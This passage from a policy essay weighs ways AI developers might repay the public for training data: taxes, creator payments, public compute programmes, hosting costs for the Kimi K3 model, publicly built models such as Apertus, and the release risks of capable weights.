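Economists worry that taxing AI companies could discourage investment and slow the spread of useful technology. A one-time tax on existing shares can't undo past investments, but Sanders's tax would also apply to each new company once its AI sales reached $200 million. Suppose a start-up is worth $4 billion and has sales of $195 million. Another $5 million in sales would cost its owners $2 billion, so they would be better off turning customers away. A tax that rose gradually would avoid this problem, though investors would still expect to keep less of any gains.

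Vincent's tax should do less damage, because it falls on rents rather than on everything a company earns. However, the chance of a large profit may have persuaded investors to back a successful company along with several others that failed. If the tax authority treats all of that profit as rent, fewer people will take the risk next time. A modest rate would limit the harm, and a company could lower its bill further by licensing its data.

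Limiting the payments to Americans is harder to defend. Sanders argues that AI draws on the knowledge of all humanity, but his bill would pay $1,000 to every American, including those who had never posted anything online, and nothing to someone in Lagos who spent years improving Wikipedia. If the fund divided its $350 billion among the world's 8.2 billion people instead, each would receive about $43.

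Sanders also compares his plan with the fund that Alaska built from its oil revenue, which has paid residents since 1982. But the oil is within Alaska's borders, and the state doesn't have to share it with the rest of the world. Alaska also built the fund without taking half of each oil company. The closest equivalent for AI would be a royalty like the one Chan and colleagues propose.

Vincent finds a single global fund morally attractive, because the data came from everywhere, but thinks national or regional funds that share some of their income are more realistic. The Cali formula shows that negotiators can at least draft a way to divide money among countries. But the United States can tax most of the leading closed developers, and American voters might not support a tax that sent most of the proceeds abroad. A fund that spent a fixed share of its income on projects anyone can use, such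 as Wikipedia's servers, would be a reasonable compromise.

### How paying creators can cost them customers

Some proposals would pay the creators whose work trains a model, rather than the public. Such payments can affect what those creators sell. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform like Shutterstock, which sells photographs and also offers an image generator trained on them. Two creators, one of higher quality than the other, sell through the platform. The platform sets one price for human work and another for AI images, and customers choose between them.

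Each creator pays to stay on the platform and takes their training data with them if they leave. Suppose staying costs $30 and creators receive 30% of the revenue from their sales. If the platform doesn't pay for training data, the weaker creator needs $100 in sales to stay. The platform wants to keep the data, so it prices human work low enough for that creator to keep selling.

Now suppose the platform must also share 30% of its AI revenue equally between the two creators. If the AI brings in $200, each gets $30. The weaker creator can now afford to stay without selling any photographs, so the platform no longer has to protect those sales. It raises the price of human work, and the weaker creator's customers switch to AI, even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before. As AI improves further, the stronger creator loses customers to it too, until the AI serves everyone.

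In the model, both creators end up with more money than they would have without compensation. Customers do worse because prices are higher, and the platform's profit falls if the law forces it to pay. Whether the creators are better off overall depends on what they wanted. A photographer who mainly needs the income may be happy to live on training payments, but one who wants people to choose and look at the photographs has lost something the payments don't replace.

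The result depends on creators being able to withdraw their data, which gives the platform a reason to protect their sales. An author whose blog a developer copied in 2020 cannot withdraw it. The model also assumes that one company sets the prices of both the human work and the AI's. The result is therefore a good warning about deals between platforms and their contributors, but it has little bearing on a tax that funds payments to everyone, whether or not they supply data. Luo and colleagues also find that if AI takes enough effort to use, some customers go back to buying human work.

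### Payment in place of weights

Money and shares do well on some of the five tests for a substitute and badly on others:

| Test | Public data trust | Vincent's tax | Sanders's bill | Cali Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it reach the same people? | Those its national funds support | Depends on national or global funds | Americans only | Many countries, if companies pay |
| Does it give the same good? | No, money and some control over use | Mostly money | No, money and votes | No, money |
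| Does it match the benefit taken? | Roughly, through a share of revenue | Roughly, through a share of rents | Poorly, since all companies give half | Roughly, through a share of profit or revenue |
| Does it resist withdrawal? | If it stays independent | Until a government repeals it | Until Congress changes the law | No, companies can stop paying |
| Does it avoid the danger? | Yes | Yes, unless it rewards risky releases | Yes | Yes |

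The second test matters most to people who wanted to use or study the model. A payment of $1,000 would buy more than four years of the $18-a-month GLM-5.3 subscription, so money can replace some of the lost use. But a researcher couldn't use it to buy Claude's weights, because Anthropic hasn't offered them for sale. A hospital that wanted the independence of running its own copy would still need an open model, which it could have downloaded without the payment.

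Vincent's tax comes closest to bridging this gap, because companies could reduce it by contributing to the commons in kind, including with model weights. A company could publish a harmless birdsong model and pay less, but it would pay the full tax if it kept private the weights of a model that could help someone make a virus, so calling a model dangerous would no longer save the company money.

The effect would then depend on how the tax authority valued the weights. If it gave the same credit for any model, companies would publish old ones of little use. If the credit rose with capability, the most dangerous releases might earn the largest tax cuts. It would be better to give credit only for weights that had passed outside tests, and to base the amount on how much they added to existing open models.

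Even then, a rich company could pay the tax and keep the weights of a safe model private. That should satisfy someone who thinks developers owe the public some return, but not someone who thinks they must publish the weights unless there is a good reason to withhold them.

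## Public compute and publicly built models

Another way to give something back to the public is to provide the means to run and build models. A large open-weight model is of little use without a lot of hardware, so many people might gain more from computing power than from another set of weights. Governments have begun to provide computing power, and a few have paid for models of their own. But most of the money comes from taxpayers, and spending it doesn't meet any obligation that developers have to the public.

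### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3, the Chinese model at the centre of the July 2026 dispute, has 2.8 trillion weights and stores most of them in 4 bits each. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the weights take up about:

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes

K3's weights take up 1,400 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI processor, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so at least 18 of them are needed just to hold the weights.

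In practice, running K3 takes more processors. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out processors, measured the download at 1,561 gigabytes, which raises the minimum to 20. The processors must also share the model equally, which K3's design allows only with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of them. Sixteen can't hold the weights, so Hyperstack used 32. They cost $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year, at a reduced rate for machines that Hyperstack can take back when it needs them.

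Newer processors have more memory. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300s. K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights for any one token, which reduces the calculation but not the memory needed, because the next token may use different weights. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, an enthusiast's post, therefore suggests keeping most of the weights in the ordinary memory of second-hand servers. That might suit a small laboratory that can tolerate slow answers. The retired teacher who wrote about beetles probably has only a laptop, which can't run K3.

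### Paying someone else to run it

She can still use K3 through a company that hosts it. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison counted seven hosts on OpenRouter, a site that passes requests to competing providers. By late November OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* listed 19, charging between $9.50 and $22.50 per million output tokens. At $15, a common price, ten 1,000-token answers a day would cost her about $4.50 a month, plus a little for the questions.

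Newer models can be cheaper still. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) reports that Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, which is the same size as K3. A million input tokens and a million output tokens together cost $12, compared with $0.75 off-peak for two less capable Chinese models.

Most organisations would also save money by using a host. Hyperstack's processors cost $64 an hour, which would buy more than 4 million output tokens at $15 per million. Ignoring input charges, a laboratory would have to generate that many tokens every hour before renting its own processors became cheaper.

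This is a good reply to the claim that open weights help only the rich, but a weaker one to people who wanted independence. Hosts generally return only the model's answers, so customers can't trace what happens inside it. Customers can also retrain the model only if the host allows it. OpenRouter doesn't offer K3 through its service for keeping requests within the EU, which could prevent a European hospital from using K3 through OpenRouter with patient records.

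Moonshot can't recall the weights it has released, but it can influence which large companies sell access to them. Its licence requires larger hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, and Interconnected calls the revenue threshold "comically low" because almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed it.

### The argument for public institutions

In *Position*, the conference version of their 2025 paper on public AI, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) call weights "inert" until someone supplies the computing power, software and expertise to use them. They want governments to pay for running and adapting open models as well as training them, and want publicly accountable institutions to host them. They point out that companies with closed models learn from their customers' questions and corrections, while the same information about an open model is scattered among many hosts.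 Closed models can therefore improve faster even when open ones start out equally good.

They reply that cheap hosting may not last. Meta has reportedly turned away from open models, and Alibaba ended free access to its Qwen coding tool in April 2026. These examples show that companies can withhold future models and end free services, but not that people will lose the models they already have. If all 19 of K3's hosts dropped it, another company could host it again from the same files. A public host could also close if a government cut its budget.

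The case for public institutions is stronger where companies have little reason to provide a service. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American project, lets researchers experiment remotely on the internal workings of open-weight models without buying the hardware. Few hosting customers would pay for this access. Sweden's GPT-SW3 began as a response to ChatGPT's poor Swedish, and a company might have considered the market for a Swedish model too small.

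*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), also distinguishes an open licence from real access. According to its foreword, no AI system has yet met the international standard for digital public goods, which is used to certify open software and data that help countries develop. This is only weak evidence that useful public models don't exist, because the people who maintain the standard are still adapting it to AI.

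### What would make a model a commons

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* asks for more than public hosting. It builds on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for showing that communities can look after shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for centuries. A commons in this sense has rules, unlike a pasture that anyone may use however they like. Ostrom found that successful communities defined who their members were, let those members change the rules, watched for abuse and punished it in proportion.

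By the same standard, weights that anyone can download are openly available but not yet a commons. The paper calls for collective control of the data and computing power as well as the weights, because whoever controls them decides what the next model will be. One of its best examples is BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that an open scientific collaboration trained on a French public supercomputer. The collaboration published the weights under a licence that restricts some uses.

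Someone who only wants to use a model doesn't need a vote on how it is run, just as a reader can borrow a book without sitting on the library's board. A vote matters more to people who want the next model to work in their language. But deciding who should have a vote is hard when the training data came from most of the world.

Collective governance also doesn't require open weights. The villagers Ostrom studied kept strangers' cattle off their pasture, and the members of an AI commons could vote to keep a dangerous model's weights private. Collective governance is therefore easier to reconcile with the misuse argument than Keller's demand for a model that everyone can download.

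### Public computing programmes

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in 2024 and gives researchers computing time, data and models. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) created a centre to run it. Jamison (2026) reports in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* that the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will operate the centre together. Kelley (2026) says in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* that the centre will help the NSF widen access to computing power.

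Through a separate programme, the NSF wants to work with state and local governments and other partners to set up regional hubs for researchers, students and educators. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the programme will begin with ten hubs. If the hubs shared the programme's $100 million equally, each would get $10 million, enough to rent about 18 copies of Hyperstack's K3 setup for a year.

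California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which a consortium must first design. Britain's AI Research Resource already has large machines, and the European Union has a network of "AI factories" built around supercomputers that its members share. The EU also plans much larger "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

| Programme | Size or funding | Intended users | Who allocates computing time |
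|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR and the NSF's hubs | $100 million for the hubs | Researchers, students and educators | Officials and programme staff |
| CalCompute | Design due by 1 January 2027 | Mainly public-interest researchers | The consortium will recommend a process |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 AI chips in its Bristol machine, with a promise to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030 | Researchers and some companies | Public bodies, after applications |
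| EU AI factories | 19 selected by October 2025 | Researchers, start-ups and small firms | European and national bodies, after applications |

None of the three operating programmes lets its users decide how computing time is allocated, which is why *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* calls NAIRR only a "quasi-commons". That seems reasonable when equipment is scarce, because a panel that compares applications may well choose better projects than a vote of everyone who wants time.

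These machines are too small to give a whole country free use of a model like K3. In Hyperstack's test, one copy on 32 processors accepted at most 49 requests at once. If the Bristol machine did nothing else and performed equally well, it could run 170 copies and handle about 8,300 requests at a time, in a country of nearly 70 million people. Better software and newer chips would raise that number, but the programmes make more sense for research than for running public chatbots.

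### Apertus and other public models

Governments can also pay to build a model from scratch. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and released the first version in September 2025. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. They respected websites' requests not to be crawled, even for pages collected before the request. A contributor who objects to AI training therefore has more say over Apertus than over most commercial models.

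The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion weights, a fortieth of K3's total. At 4 bits each, they would take up 35 gigabytes and fit on a single 80-gigabyte processor. A hospital could afford to run that privately and could check what the model was trained on, because the data is public. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit, offers Apertus free to everyone else on donated computers in several countries.

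Apertus was well behind the best closed models when it came out, and those models have improved a great deal since. Its successor, Apertus 1.5, would have needed an unusually large improvement to catch up. The gap may not matter to someone translating a leaflet into Romansh, but a laboratory that wanted Claude's weights for difficult research would find Apertus a poor substitute.

Money is one reason for the gap. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, received more than 10 million processor-hours on four public supercomputers. At Hyperstack's rate of $2 per processor-hour, that would cost about $20 million, less than some companies reportedly spend on private datasets alone. Tan and colleagues find the consortium's models "unremarkable" beside Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi, though OpenEuroLLM's are mostly small and the project has only just received this computing time.

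Europe has also divided its resources. Public projects built separate models for French, Finnish, Swedish, Italian and Norwegian, and none had enough computing power to build a frontier model. Tan and colleagues favour pooling resources, as European countries did to build Airbus aircraft. That would probably produce a better model, though its developers might pay less attention to Norwegian.

A public model doesn't have to lead the field to be widely used. The non-profit LAION built CLAP, a model for matching sound with text, with the help of public supercomputers. People downloaded it 14 million times in January 2026, compared with 6 million for Meta's popular Llama 3.1 8B. Public money may achieve more in neglected areas like this than in a race with Anthropic and OpenAI. For instance, a model that identifies beetles might please our teacher more than a slightly better chatbot.

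### Who pays

A computing cluster that taxpayers fund may be an excellent investment, but it doesn't settle any debt that AI developers owe the public for its data. The teacher who wrote for Wikipedia would be paying for her own compensation through her taxes.

Public compute can benefit the companies that supposedly owe the public. Tan and colleagues note that Meta and other companies that publish models would gain if governments paid to run them. Much of the money would also go to chipmakers like Nvidia. Governments may still have good reasons to buy the chips, such as training students or reducing their dependence on foreign companies, but those reasons don't depend on whether developers used public material.

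Developers can pay part of the cost by donating. Companies including Microsoft and OpenAI donated service credits to the NAIRR pilot. Credits help researchers immediately, but researchers can spend them only on the donor's products. Cash would let an independent body choose which machines to buy and which models to run.

A levy would be more dependable than donations. In the example of Vincent's tax, the company that accounted for half of its data's contribution still owed tax on $2.5 billion a year, so at a 20% rate it would pay $500 million. That money would rent nearly 900 copies of Hyperstack's setup for a year. If a government set it aside for public compute, the public would get a real return from developers, and even companies that withheld their weights would have to pay. But if the government cut its research budget by the same amount, researchers would be no better off.

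### Paying the projects that supplied the data

Developers could instead fund the institutions that maintain the commons. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among the customers of Wikimedia Enterprise, its paid service for heavy users.

These companies are buying a service, so their payments are not quite repayment for past use. Wikipedia's text remains free, and a developer that copied it years ago owes nothing for that copying under a contract it signs today. The fees also do not depend on how much a company earns from its models. Still, they help pay for servers that crawlers have made more expensive to run, and they go to an institution that looks after the work.

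This kind of support is also cheap compared with computing power. Renting one copy of K3 for a year costs $560,000. The same money could pay several engineers to keep a shared archive online, and the archive would still be useful after K3 was obsolete. This support is therefore a particularly good choice for someone who cares about future contributors and readers.

Wikimedia has an unusually well-known product to sell, but volunteers who maintain a small software library, or a dictionary of a language with few speakers, may have no staff to negotiate a contract. A common fund could support them, which is how Chan and colleagues propose using the income from a public data trust. The fund would have to avoid depending on a few AI companies, or its managers might hesitate to criticise them.

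### If a public model became dangerous

Nobody has a strong reason to fear that the first version of Apertus will help someone start a pandemic. But if public models become as capable as the best closed ones, publishing their weights will carry the same risk of catastrophic misuse as publishing a company's. A university can't recall weights after people download them either, and public funding doesn't make them less useful to an attacker.

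Public models might have weaker safeguards. Tan and colleagues argue that open models are often less safe than closed ones because testing and monitoring need steady funding, which volunteers and small organisations often lack. They add that developers make important safety decisions when they choose the training data, long before release. A public project should therefore pay for safety work from the beginning.

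Full openness also makes it easier to undo safety filtering. If a project removed material about dangerous viruses from its training data and then published the data and code, as supporters of open source would like, someone with enough computing power could put the material back and train the model again. Few attackers could afford to do this for a large model, but it becomes easier as hardware gets cheaper. Two Asian Development Bank officials also warn, in their foreword to the United Nations University report, that requiring full openness could increase the risk of misuse.

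A public institution has less reason than a company to exaggerate the danger of releasing weights to protect its sales, but it may have other reasons to judge badly. A minister who has spent heavily on a national model might want to publish it for prestige, or keep it for the security services. Public and private models should therefore face the same independent tests. Public funding wouldn't make a model that failed them any safer to release, but it would give taxpayers a strong claim to supervised use of it.

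### Compute in place of weights

These returns do well on different parts of the five tests for a substitute:

| Test | Public compute | A public model such as Apertus | Payments to commons projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it reach the same people? | Mostly researchers and small firms in one country or region | Yes, and it runs on cheaper hardware | It reaches everyone who uses the projects |
| Does it give the same good? | The means to run other models | Yes, but a much weaker model | No, it maintains shared work |
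| Does it match the benefit taken? | Only if developers pay in proportion | Only if developers pay in proportion | Poorly, since fees depend on the service |
| Does it resist withdrawal? | No, governments can cut budgets | Yes, though updates may stop | Only while contracts last |
| Does it avoid the danger? | Yes, if the operator supervises its use | Yes, at its present ability | Yes |

Public compute works best alongside open weights. A university with time on a public machine can study and retrain K3, which it couldn't do through an ordinary hosting service. But if every leading developer kept its weights private, that machine could run only older models and publicly built ones, and would be a poor substitute for access to the leading models.

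A developer that withholds its model's weights could give the public more in return for its data by letting a public laboratory run the model. The weights would stay in a secure facility, where researchers chosen by an independent panel could study the model's internals and retrain it. The developer would pay for the processors but couldn't turn away its critics. Researchers would get much of what they wanted from a download, though they would still have to apply. The arrangement would also create a second copy for spies to steal, so a government should accept the weights only if it can protect them as well as the developer does.
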